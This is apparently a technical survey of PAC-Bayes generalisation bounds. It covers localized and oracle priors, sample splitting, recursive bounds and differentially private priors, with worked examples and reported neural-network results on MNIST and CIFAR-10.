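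Jensen's inequality no longer handles the two logarithms when a bound must hold with high probability rather than on average. Catoni controls them with a second exponential inequality and combines the two inequalities by Cauchy-Schwarz, which doubles the confidence term from $\ln(1/\delta)$ to $2\ln(1/\delta)$. The monograph gives an example with a sample of 1,000, a lowest achievable measured risk of 20%, 99% confidence, and an "empirical dimension" of 10, which plays the role of a parameter count. The localized bound is 33.2%, compared with 35.5% for Catoni's corresponding unlocalized bound.

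The improvement is modest. The elaborate bounds have looser constants and improve on the simpler ones only when the sample is large compared with the complexity of the model, so Catoni advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first.

### The oracle prior

The Gibbs prior was Catoni's guess at something better. Suppose we have settled on a learning method that turns each sample $S$ into a posterior $Q(S)$. Among all legal priors, which one has the smallest KL divergence on average? The answer is the average of the posteriors over all the samples that might have been drawn,

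$$P^*=\mathbb{E}_S[Q(S)],$$

known as the *oracle prior*. van Erven reports that McAllester called it "Langford's prior" at a 2013 workshop, because John Langford had apparently noticed its optimality years earlier.

The proof is an identity that Catoni gives. For any fixed prior $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(S)\|P)\big]=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(S)\|P^*)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P).$$

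This follows from splitting $\ln(Q/P)$ into $\ln(Q/P^*)+\ln(P^*/P)$. The second term doesn't depend on the sample, so averaging it over $Q(S)$ and then over samples is the same as averaging it over $P^*$. That average is $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P)$, which is never negative and is zero only when $P=P^*$.

The remaining term, $\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{KL}(Q(S)\|P^*)]$, is the *mutual information* between the sample and the chosen predictor. It measures, in nats, how much the predictor reveals about the sample that produced it. Suppose there are 1,000 predictors, and training always settles on one of the same four, each for a quarter of the possible samples. With a uniform prior, the KL term is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, for every posterior. The oracle prior puts a quarter of its weight on each of the four, which reduces the term to $\ln 4$, or 1.4 nats. The 5.5-nat reduction comes from knowing which predictors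 training tends to produce.

No valid prior can remove the 1.4 nats, because we have to choose one prior before seeing the sample and use it for every sample. If training always gave the same posterior, the prior could match it exactly and the KL divergence would be zero. When the posterior varies with the sample, a fixed prior must differ from it for at least some samples, and the average posterior is the prior that minimises the expected divergence. Even this oracle prior doesn't help when the model memorises coin flips. Averaging the posteriors over all possible labels gives the uniform distribution over lookup tables, so the mutual information for 1,000 examples is the full 693 nats.

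The oracle prior is closest to the posterior only on average over samples. For the sample at hand, the posterior itself would be a closer prior, but the prior cannot depend on the sample. Another version of the oracle prior holds part of the data fixed and averages over the rest, which matters for sample splitting.

Nobody can compute $P^*$ either, so Catoni approximated it with a Gibbs prior. The monograph suggests a smaller $\gamma$ for the prior than for the posterior, because an average of many posteriors should be more spread out than any one of them. According to Alquier, researchers largely missed the technique and later rediscovered it under the name "mutual information bounds".

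### The theorem of Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor

In 2013, Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor took localization to its simplest form. They gave the prior and the posterior the same strength $\tau$, so that $P=P^D_\tau$ and $Q=P^S_\tau$, and showed that the KL divergence between the two has a ceiling that doesn't involve the data at all. Write $\ell$ for the usual confidence term, $\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

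$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L_D(Q)\big)\le\frac1m\left(\frac{\tau^2}{2m}+\tau\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{m}}+\ell\right).$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the ceiling on the KL divergence.

We can derive this from Maurer's bound in a few lines, starting from a step that Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2016), in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*, set out. The log ratio of $Q$ to $P$ is $\tau(L_D(h)-L_S(h))$ plus a constant. Averaging it under $Q$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, and the fact that $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ can't be negative limits the constant. The result is

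$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\tau\big[L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)\big]-\tau\big[L_D(P)-L_S(P)\big].$$

So the divergence is large only if the gap between true and measured risk is large for $Q$ or for $P$. But Maurer's bound limits both gaps, and the limit for $Q$ depends on the divergence itself. Write $K$ for the divergence. Using the simpler square-root form of the bound,

$$K\le\tau\sqrt{\frac{K+\ell}{2m}}+\tau\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2m}}.$$

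Solving for $K$ gives exactly $\tau\sqrt{2\ell/m}+\tau^2/(2m)$. (Oneto and colleagues restate the theorem with $\tau^2/m$, which is looser.)

The table below shows what the theorem gives for 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and a measured risk of 5%. The last column uses the flat prior $P_0$ instead and assumes the worst case, in which the Gibbs posterior is $\tau$ nats from $P_0$. The posterior can't be farther than that because the loss is at most 1.

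| $\tau$ | What the $\tau^2$ term adds to the right-hand side | Ceiling on KL, in nats | True risk at most | True risk at most, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 4.6 | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 91 | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,407 | 52.5% | 71.2% |

At small $\tau$, the localized prior adds almost nothing to the bound. But the $\tau^2$ term grows a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in $\tau$, and by the time $\tau$ equals the number of examples, it is much larger than all the other terms.

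The theorem requires us to fix $\tau$ before seeing the data. Oneto and colleagues relax this by choosing $\tau$ from a grid, which adds a term logarithmic in the number of values tried. They also tighten the ceiling slightly by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the prior's gap, which they can do because the localized prior doesn't depend on the sample. On a toy problem with linear separators, they found that choosing $\tau$ from a grid loosened the bound less than fixing a bad $\tau$ in advance.

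### The objection of Dziugaite and Roy

Apart from the measured risk, the bound of Lever and colleagues depends only on $\tau$, $m$ and $\delta$, and it holds for every data distribution. Dziugaite and Roy pointed out that if the Gibbs posterior badly overfits on even one distribution at some $\tau$, the bound must be large enough to cover that case. It is then equally large for all the distributions on which the posterior works well.

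The lookup tables show how much this weakens the bound. With 10,000 coin-flip labels and $\tau=10{,}000$, the posterior gets 27% of the sample wrong and has a true risk of 50%. The kl between those two numbers is 0.11, so no valid right-hand side can be below 0.11 at that $\tau$. Even a classifier that made no mistakes on real data would get a bound of at least 10%. At $\tau=100{,}000$ the tables fit the coin flips almost perfectly, so no bound of this kind can guarantee an error rate much below 50% on any dataset. Better constants or a cleverer proof wouldn't remove this limit.

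This matters because neural networks work best at large values of $\tau$. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on MNIST with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which adds noise to each training step so that, after enough steps, the weights are approximately a draw from a Gibbs posterior. (Such a draw is also differentially private, which Dziugaite and Roy make use of.) With random labels, the network began to overfit heavily once $\tau$ passed the number of training examples, as the theorem predicts. With the true labels it did not, and the gap between training and test error shrank again at the largest values of $\tau$. At $\tau=3{,}000$ the test error was 12% and the bound of Lever and colleagues was 26%. The test error fell to 7% at 30,000 and 6% at 100,000, but the bound was 100% at both values.

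The objection defeats the 2013 theorem, but not localization in general. Catoni's bounds keep the measured risk and the divergence from $P^S_\gamma$, which both differ between easy and hard data. Lever and colleagues replaced the divergence with its worst case, which made the bound easy to compute but unable to distinguish easy data from hard data.

### Neural networks

Bounds that keep the divergence require computing it. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, gives a bound that replaces it with a more intuitive quantity, the share of the prior's weight on predictors whose measured risk is similar to or lower than that of the chosen predictor. The larger that share, the smaller the gap between true and measured risk. For a 1% test error with 10,000 MNIST images and $\tau=100{,}000$, the prior would need to put a weight of only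 about $e^{-100}$, or $4\times10^{-44}$, on networks with a training error below 0.1%. This requirement is modest because 100 nats is small relative to 10,000 examples. But in practice, drawing from the prior at random will never find such a network, and Maurer concedes that the bound "seems incomputable".

Later the same year there was a way around this. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use an identity from statistical mechanics for the distance between the Gibbs posterior and its starting distribution:

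$$\mathrm{KL}(P^S_\tau\|P_0)=\int_0^\tau\big[L_S(P^S_\gamma)-L_S(P^S_\tau)\big]\,d\gamma.$$

In practice, one trains at a series of increasing values of $\gamma$, plots the average training error at each, and measures the area between that curve and its final level. For 1,000 memorised coin flips, the curve falls slowly and the area approaches 693 nats as $\tau$ grows, the same penalty as before. With real labels, the error drops while $\gamma$ is still small, so the area is much smaller. Two networks that both end with zero training error can therefore get very different bounds, which was not possible with the theorem of Lever and colleagues.

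Maurer and colleagues say that earlier work on generalisation seems to have overlooked this identity, but Catoni's localized bounds contain the same integral, starting at the prior's $\gamma$ instead of zero. Localization cuts off the left end of the curve, where the training error is highest.

On the image data sets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the bounds of Maurer and colleagues came close to the test error for true labels and stayed above it for random ones. The computed values are not rigorous certificates, though, because nobody can sample exactly from a Gibbs posterior over a network's weights, and the known guarantees for SGLD are too weak to determine how far off the samples are. Maurer and colleagues therefore add a heuristic calibration, which relies on the true error being 50% under random two-class labels. Their prior is an ordinary Gaussian, not a localized one.

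For neural networks, localization has so far been more useful for explaining why good bounds are possible than for producing them. Computing a numerical bound with a stated probability of failure requires a prior that one can write down and sample from.

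## Sample splitting: tuning the prior on data that the bound does not count

Sample splitting trains the prior on some of the examples and measures the risk in the bound only on the rest. It can be used for neural networks, for which nobody can compute a localized prior, and most of the tightest published PAC-Bayes bounds for image classifiers come from it.

### The procedure

A developer divides $n$ examples into two parts, without looking at what the examples contain. Call them $S_1$ and $S_2$, and let $m$ be the number of examples in $S_2$. The developer trains a model on part 1 and centres the prior on it, then trains the posterior on all $n$ examples by any method. The measured risk comes from part 2 alone. In the form that *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* gives, Maurer's bound becomes

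$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_{S_2}(Q)\,\|\,L_D(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{S_1})+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the posterior has a KL divergence of 2,000 nats from a prior chosen without data. With $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.20, and a measured risk of 5% gives a bound of 30%. If the developer instead splits the data in half and trains the prior on part 1, the divergence might fall to 50 nats. The denominator halves to 5,000, but the right-hand side still falls to 0.012. If the measured risk on part 2 is also 5%, the bound is 9.0%.

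Because the split halves the denominator, it tightens the bound only if the KL divergence falls by slightly more than half. If the untuned prior had been only 100 nats from the posterior, the tuned one would have to be within about 46 nats. The size of part 2 also limits how tight the bound can be with any prior. With 9,900 examples in part 1 and 100 in part 2, a measured risk of 5% gives a bound of 16%, even if the prior and posterior are identical.

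The split keeps the bound valid only if part 2 has no influence on the prior. A developer who computes the bound on part 2, dislikes the result and retrains the prior has used part 2 to choose the prior. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same point about test sets: "It's not about how you call it, it's about how you use it!" The exception is that part 2 can be used to choose among $K$ priors that were all trained on part 1, if the usual $\ln K$ nats are added to the bound's complexity term.

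### The conditional oracle prior

The oracle prior averages the posterior over all possible samples. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, by Dziugaite, Roy and three colleagues, gives the corresponding prior for a split sample. Hold part 1 fixed, imagine drawing part 2 again and again, and average the posteriors that result:

$$P^*(S_1)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(S)\mid S_1\big].$$

This is the *conditional oracle prior*. Its expected KL divergence from the posterior is the conditional mutual information $I(h;S\mid S_1)$, which measures how much the chosen predictor $h$ reveals about the sample once part 1 is known.

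In the earlier example, training always settles on one of four predictors, each equally often, so the oracle prior is $\ln 4$ nats from the posterior. If part 1 always narrows the choice to two, the conditional oracle prior is $\ln 2$ nats away. But if part 1 was half of the data, the number of nats per evaluation example hasn't changed, and the bound is slightly looser because the confidence term is also divided by fewer examples.

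Dziugaite and colleagues turned this comparison into an exact condition. They used a simpler bound than Maurer's, which is linear in the KL divergence:

$$L_D(Q)\le\frac{L_S(Q)}{c}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{2c(1-c)\,n},$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. For the split version, replace $S$ with $S_2$ and $n$ with $m$. On average over samples, the split with its conditional oracle prior gives a tighter bound than the full sample with the ordinary oracle prior exactly when

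$$\frac{I(h;S)}{n}-\frac{I(h;S\mid S_1)}{m}\;>\;2(1-c)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{S_2}(Q)-L_S(Q)\big]+\frac{n-m}{nm}\ln\frac1\delta.$$

The left-hand side is the saving in nats per example. The first term on the right is positive if the posterior does worse on part 2 than on the whole sample, which can happen when part 1 has more influence on training. It is zero if the developer splits the data at random. The last term is the increase from spreading the confidence term over fewer examples. For 10,000 examples split in half, it is 0.0003.

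The ordinary oracle prior is the best data-independent prior for this bound, so a split that meets the condition beats every data-independent prior, including those chosen with perfect knowledge of the distribution $D$.

A random half can't meet this condition if the prior may be any distribution. The total information $I(h;S)$ is the information about part 1 plus the information about part 2 given part 1. Because the parts are independent, the second term is at least the information about part 2 alone, which for a random half equals the information about part 1 on average. So at least half the nats remain after conditioning, and the bound divides them by half as many examples. To beat the oracle prior, part 1 has to contain the examples that influence the result most. In practice nobody has the oracle prior, and a random split can still easily beat any prior that people can write down.

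### An example where data are necessary

In neural network training, the first examples processed can have an outsized influence. Dziugaite and colleagues built a small linear model with this property. Each of 100 examples has a random label, +1 or −1, and an input with two parts. One part is a fixed vector multiplied by the label, so it determines the label. The other is 1,000 coordinates of noise. The algorithm goes through the data once and adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights, with a step size of 1 for the first example, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. At the end it adds Gaussian noise to the weights, which gives a posterior.

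The resulting classifier is almost always right because the signal adds up over the examples. But each input also adds noise to the weights, with variance proportional to the square of its step size, so the first 24 examples contribute 98% of the variance from the data. The oracle prior has to be wide enough to allow for the full variance. A prior that depends on those 24 examples can be centred on the noise they added, so it only has to allow for the remaining 2%.

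The best linear bound with a data-independent prior is at least 1.1, which is vacuous. Using the first 24 examples for the prior and the other 76 for evaluation gives a bound of about 0.15. The constants printed in the paper's appendix give only about 0.3 instead of 1.1, apparently because of a slip. If the variance of the added noise is 1 instead of 4, the formulas give about 1.05 without the split and 0.10 with it, so the conclusion stands. In that case, the split reduces the KL divergence from about 50 nats to about 1.

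### Trained priors for neural networks

Nobody has a formula for the average result of training a neural network, so Dziugaite and colleagues approximated the conditional oracle prior. They trained a network with SGD on all the data and centred a Gaussian posterior on its final weights. For the prior, they ran SGD again on only the first part of the data, with the same starting weights and order of examples, so the two runs were identical until the first part ran out. The distance between the two runs' final weights determined most of the KL divergence.

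This worked because most of the variability in SGD comes early in training. Two runs that share their first steps end up much closer together than two independent runs. To find out how much better the true conditional average might be, the researchers also gave the prior's run an extra independent sample in place of the missing data. The extra sample helped when the first part was small, but once the first part reached 40% of the data, the prior trained on that part alone was just as close to the final weights.

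On MNIST, the best bound for a network trained this way was 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier published bound, by Zhou and colleagues in 2019. In all three settings tested, on MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, the best bound used some data for the prior. Training for longer made the bounds looser, apparently because the extra steps moved the weights in ways the prior couldn't predict.

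The researchers then trained the posterior to minimise the bound itself. For a fully connected network on MNIST, a prior centred on the random starting weights gave a test error of 11.6% and a bound of 30.3%. When they trained the prior on 70% of the data, the test error was 2.2% and the bound was 3.1%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the best bound was about 23% for a classifier with about 20% error. Ordinary training of the same network gave about 16% error, so the guarantee came with some loss of accuracy.

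### Recovering the evidence that a split discards

Splitting doesn't always help. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the method to Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, who found in 2007 that using part of the data for the prior sometimes made the bound worse. Splitting makes the denominator smaller, and the bound doesn't account for how strong the evidence for the prior is. Suppose one prior came from 100 examples and another from 100,000, and both are 50 nats from the posterior. If part 2 and the measured risk are also the same, the two bounds are equal.

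Mhammedi and colleagues offered a partial remedy in 2019. They used part 1 to train both the prior and a single reference predictor, then bounded the posterior's *excess loss*, its risk minus the reference predictor's risk. Two good classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so the difference between their losses varies less than either loss, and a bound that accounts for variance can be tighter. But they still had to bound the reference predictor's own risk using only part 2.

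Wu and colleagues removed this restriction with a simple identity. For a prior $P$ trained on part 1 and any number $\gamma$,

$$L_D(Q)=\big[L_D(Q)-\gamma L_D(P)\big]+\gamma L_D(P).$$

The last term is $\gamma$ times the true risk of the prior $P$. Although $P$ is the prior for part 2, it is also a posterior relative to an earlier prior $P_0$ fixed without data. A posterior may depend on any of the data, so the developer can apply Maurer's bound to $P$ using all $n$ examples, including those in part 2, which were not used to train $P$.

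The term in brackets is an excess loss relative to the prior's loss scaled by $\gamma$, and the developer bounds it on part 2 with $P$ as the prior. For one predictor drawn from $Q$ and one drawn from $P$, the excess loss on an example is 1 if only the first is wrong, $1-\gamma$ if both are wrong, 0 if neither is, and $-\gamma$ if only the second is. Maurer's bound is loose for a quantity with four possible values, so Wu and colleagues rewrote it as a weighted sum of three yes-or-no quantities and bounded each one separately. The developer must not choose $\gamma$ using part 2, but can select it from a grid by adding the usual logarithmic term to the bound.

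The same identity applies to $P$, so the developer can split part 1 again, and so on. With $T$ parts there is a chain of distributions, each of which serves as the prior for the next. If $E_t$ is the bound on the excess loss at step $t$, the bound on the risk is

$$B_t=E_t+\gamma_t B_{t-1}.$$

The experiments always used $\gamma = 1/2$. With MNIST split into eight parts, the first distribution was trained on only 469 of the 60,000 images, and the bound on its risk was 61.2%. The chain halves this figure seven times, so it adds only about half a percentage point to the final bound.

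The chain also makes its largest changes while the bound still counts nearly all the data. At the second step, the new distribution was about 1,800 nats from the previous one, but the denominator was 59,532 examples. The last step had only 30,000 evaluation examples, but by then the distance was about 18 nats.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with three others, using the same kind of network for all four. The table gives averages over five runs.

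| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained prior, all data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Split in half | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Split in half, with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 parts | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
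| Recursive, 8 parts | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

When the data is split into only two parts, the recursive bound is looser than the bound from the 2019 excess-loss method, although the classifier is better. The recursive bound tightens as the chain gets longer. These are not the tightest known bounds for the two data sets, and a 9.7% error is high for MNIST, where the networks that Dziugaite and colleagues trained had 2.2% error and a 3.1% bound. The experiment is evidence that, for a fixed network, recursion uses a given amount of data better than a single split does.

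*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) restates the recursive bound for any loss function and applies it to reinforcement learning, where losses are not binary.

### Is it only a test-set bound?

A developer who has trained a good model on part 1 could stop training and use part 2 as an ordinary test set. The resulting guarantee would need no prior, posterior or KL divergence. If the posterior hardly moves away from that model, a PAC-Bayes bound seems to be a complicated way to do the same thing.

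Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, compared the formulas. The standard test-set bound, known as the Chernoff bound, is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_{S_2}(h)\,\|\,L_D(h)\big)\le\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{m}.$$

If the posterior equals the prior, Maurer's bound is the same as the Chernoff test-set bound except for an extra $\ln(2\sqrt m)/m$ on the right. With 5,000 evaluation examples and a measured risk of 5%, the Chernoff bound is 5.8% and Maurer's is 6.3%. The 50 nats of KL divergence in the earlier example raise Maurer's bound to 9.0%. PAC-Bayes therefore gives a better bound only if training on part 2 improves the predictor enough to offset the KL term. The model trained on part 1 alone would have a test-set bound worse than 9.0% only if its measured error were above about 8%.

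PAC-Bayes should help most on very small data sets, where setting aside test examples hurts training badly. To see how tight PAC-Bayes bounds could get, Foong and colleagues optimised both the prior and the form of the bound for artificial classification problems with about 30 to 60 examples. The resulting bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound but not with the *binomial tail* bound, which calculates the exact probability of seeing so few errors. With one error on 30 test examples, for instance, the binomial tail bound is 14.9%, the Chernoff bound is 17.7%, and Maurer's bound with a KL of zero is 25.1%. They proved that no choice within the usual family of PAC-Bayes theorems reduces to the binomial tail bound when the posterior equals the prior, so closing this gap would require a new kind of proof.

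PAC-Bayes fares no better on larger data sets. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reanalysed 14 published results for neural networks with trained priors. In 13 of them, a test-set bound on the prior was tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound on the posterior. They also point out that a tight bound needs a narrow prior, which forces the posterior to stay very close to the prior.

This isn't true of all PAC-Bayes bounds, and the same paper gives a counterexample with two predictors and 500 examples, where one predictor makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. A uniform prior over the two has an average measured risk of 25%, so no test-set bound on the prior can go below that. The posterior that favours the perfect predictor has a KL divergence of only about 0.7 nats from the prior, and its PAC-Bayes bound is 6.2%. PAC-Bayes helps when the prior leaves open a choice that the remaining data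 can settle with a small KL divergence. Little choice remains once a network has been trained to convergence on part 1.

Another complaint is that a bound with a trained prior may not explain why neural networks work on new data, which many researchers want generalisation bounds to do. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, measured a network's distance from the prior by the length of the shortest description they could find for it. This let them adjust how much of the learning took place after the prior was fixed. When they trained the prior on part 1, the best bound came from almost no further learning. The KL term was close to zero, leaving essentially a test-set bound on the prior. A simple test-set bound for a prior trained on a small fraction of the data matched or beat the trained-prior bounds in earlier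 papers.

They concluded that such a bound explains only the step from the prior to the posterior, although nearly all the learning happened while the prior was being trained. Their alternative is a data-free prior that favours networks with short descriptions. On MNIST they compressed a network to 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,100 nats. This prior gives a bound of 100% when the labels are shuffled, and it gives better bounds for networks whose structure suits the data. But its bounds are much looser than those from a trained prior: 11.6% against 1.4% on MNIST, 58.2% against 16.6% on CIFAR-10, and 93.5% against 40.9% on ImageNet.

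Dziugaite and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and keep a small test set. But they argue that a test set only confirms that a classifier generalises, whereas a bound with a partly trained prior is evidence about the training algorithm. If SGD's final weights are predictable from the first part of the data, the rest of the data can't have changed them much, which is a reason to expect that the network hasn't memorised the later examples. This defence is reasonable for the last stretch of training, but it doesn't cover the first, which is what Lotfi and colleagues objected to.

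The recursive bound goes further toward meeting that objection, because its chain starts from an untrained prior and the bound includes a KL term for every step of the learning. In the eight-part MNIST run, nearly all the KL comes from the first few steps, when the classifier improves most. However, the recursive bound of 15.8% is not competitive as a certificate. The same classifier's 9.7% error on the 10,000 separate test images would by itself give a Chernoff bound of about 10.5%, though this would require 10,000 more labelled examples.

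### Where the tightest bounds stand

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (November 2026) still describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. For a developer with plenty of independent labelled examples, a test set remains the simplest way to certify a finished model. Splitting for a PAC-Bayes bound has narrower advantages. Part 2 can both train the model and certify it, and the guarantee covers every posterior at once.

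Another approach avoids losing evaluation data. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) trains the prior with a differentially private version of SGD, which limits how much any single example can affect the prior. The same examples can then be used both to train the prior and to measure the risk.

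## Differentially private and stable priors: using the same data, weakly

A prior fitted to the evaluation data invalidates Maurer's bound because it can fit chance features of the sample, such as which coin flips came up heads. If swapping any single example barely changes the prior, the prior can depend only weakly on such features, and the bound should need only a small correction. Differential privacy makes this precise and gives a formula for the correction.

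### Differential privacy and max-information

Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists developed differential privacy in the 2000s as a way to publish statistics about people without revealing any one person's record. A randomised algorithm $A$ is *$\varepsilon$-differentially private* if, for every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in a single example, and every set $B$ of possible outputs,

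$$\Pr[A(S)\in B]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in B].$$

Swapping one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 1% when $\varepsilon=0.01$, but can multiply it by 2.7 when $\varepsilon=1$. The inequality must hold for all pairs of samples, including ones nobody would collect. An algorithm whose output depends on the data must also be random, because if a swap changes a deterministic algorithm's output, the probability of the new output goes from zero to one. The lookup tables also violate the inequality, because changing one recorded label rules out every table that fitted the old sample.

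Anything a developer computes from a private output, without using the data again, keeps the same privacy guarantee. So the developer can get a private prior by choosing a weight vector privately and centring a Gaussian on it.

The link to PAC-Bayes bounds is a quantity called *max-information*, which measures how strongly an algorithm's output depends on its sample. Let $S'$ now be a fresh sample, independent of $A(S)$. The max-information with slack $\alpha$ is the smallest $k$ such that, for every event $E$,

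$$\Pr[(S,A(S))\in E]\;\le\;e^{k}\,\Pr[(S',A(S))\in E]+\alpha.$$

If the max-information is $k$, the probability that the bound fails on a sample with a prior from that same sample is at most $e^k$ times the probability that it fails with a prior from a different sample, plus $\alpha$.

Privacy limits $k$. Replacing all $m$ examples one at a time multiplies any probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon m}$, so $k$ is at most $\varepsilon m$ even with no slack. For 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 100 nats. A little slack helps a lot, because a random sample rarely produces the worst case at every swap and most of the changes cancel. Dwork and colleagues proved that

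$$k\le\frac{\varepsilon^2m}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(2/\alpha)}{2}},$$

which is only 2 nats for $\alpha=0.025$.

### The bound for private priors

Dziugaite and Roy used max-information to extend Maurer's bound to private priors. For each fixed prior $P$, call a sample *bad* if Maurer's inequality, with failure probability $\delta'$, is false for some posterior. A random sample is bad with probability at most $\delta'$, and this still holds if the prior came from an independent sample. If the prior came from the same sample, the limit rises to $e^k\delta'+\alpha$, by the definition of max-information. Setting $\delta'=e^{-k}(\delta-\alpha)$ brings the limit back to $\delta$. Since $\delta'$ enters Maurer's bound only through $\ln(1/\delta')$, the factor $e^k$ adds $k$ nats to the numerator.

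With $\alpha=\delta/2$, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L_D(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The last two terms account for the prior's dependence on the data. For 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, they add about 0.0002 when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about 0.51 when $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the bound guarantees only that the risk is below about 40%, even for a classifier with no measured errors whose posterior equals the prior. More data doesn't help much, because $\varepsilon^2/2$ does not shrink with $m$. For that term to shrink as fast as the rest of the bound, $\varepsilon$ has to fall like $1/\sqrt m$.

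A private prior can still give a better bound than sample splitting. Suppose again that the measured risk is 5% and the prior is 50 nats from the posterior. Splitting 10,000 examples in half gave a bound of 9.0%. A private prior that uses all of them gives 9.2% with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 7.8% with $\varepsilon=0.01$, so it gives the better bound once $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.09. But a prior that depends so little on the data may be more than 50 nats from the posterior.

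Rivasplata and colleagues extended the argument beyond Maurer's bound. Their method converts any PAC-Bayes bound for data-free priors into one for private priors, with the same added terms. *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (2025) also gives a version for priors that a private mechanism selects.

### Drawing a prior from a Gibbs posterior

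The standard way to choose something good privately is the *exponential mechanism*, which draws one option at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with quality. For predictors, this amounts to one draw from the Gibbs posterior, with weights proportional to $e^{-\tau L_S(h)}$. If the loss on each example lies in an interval of length $\Delta$, swapping one example changes the average loss by at most $\Delta/m$. The exponential then changes by a factor of at most $e^{\tau\Delta/m}$, and so does the constant that normalises the probabilities. The draw is therefore private with

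$$\varepsilon=\frac{2\tau\Delta}{m}.$$

For 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon=0.01$ allows $\tau=50$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows $\tau=500$. Neural networks work best at much higher values of $\tau$.

The loss also has to be bounded. Networks normally train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the right label, and this has no upper limit. Dziugaite and Roy kept the network's probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the loss stays between 0 and 4. For a given $\varepsilon$, this range permits only a quarter of the $\tau$ that a loss between 0 and 1 would.

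A harder problem is that nobody can sample exactly from a Gibbs posterior over a large network's weights. SGLD, a noisy form of gradient descent, approaches it in the limit, but its output after finitely many steps need not be $\varepsilon$-private. Dziugaite and Roy get around this by using a Gaussian prior centred on a weight vector. Moving the centre slightly hardly changes the KL divergence to a given posterior, so the centre only needs to be near a private one.

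They measure nearness with the *2-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest root-mean-square distance between paired draws from two distributions, over all ways of pairing them. If SGLD's output distribution is close to the Gibbs posterior in this distance, its output is probably close to some exact, private draw, and the bound holds with a small addition to the KL term. For example, suppose the posterior is itself a Gibbs distribution around the prior, with $\tau=10{,}000$ and $\Delta=4$. If the distance between the two centres, over all the weights together, is a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation, the addition is at most 2.8 nats.

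The actual centre need not be private. Its weights could encode the whole training set in their low-order digits and the bound would still hold, because those digits have almost no effect on the KL divergence. The bound does require SGLD to have run long enough to be near its target. Under conditions on the loss, SGLD is guaranteed to get there eventually, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with $\tau$, and nobody can measure the remaining distance in a real training run.

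Dziugaite and Roy tested the method on MNIST. They first ran SGLD at $\tau=1{,}000$ to get the prior's centre, which added about one percentage point to the bound, and then trained the posterior around it at higher values of $\tau$. The bound was 21% at $\tau=3{,}000$, 35% at 30,000 and 65% at 100,000. These bounds are tighter than those from the theorem of Lever and colleagues, but still well above the test error. Most of the looseness came from estimating the KL divergence with 100,000 networks drawn from the prior, because in so many dimensions such draws hardly ever land near the networks that fit best.

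### The Entropy-SGLD experiments

Dziugaite and Roy used the same idea to repair the bound for Entropy-SGD. Their repaired algorithm, Entropy-SGLD, adds noise to the prior's centre, which in the long run becomes a single draw from a differentially private distribution. With $\tau=\sqrt m$ and a loss between 0 and 4, $\varepsilon$ is $8/\sqrt m$, or about 0.033 for MNIST's 60,000 images.

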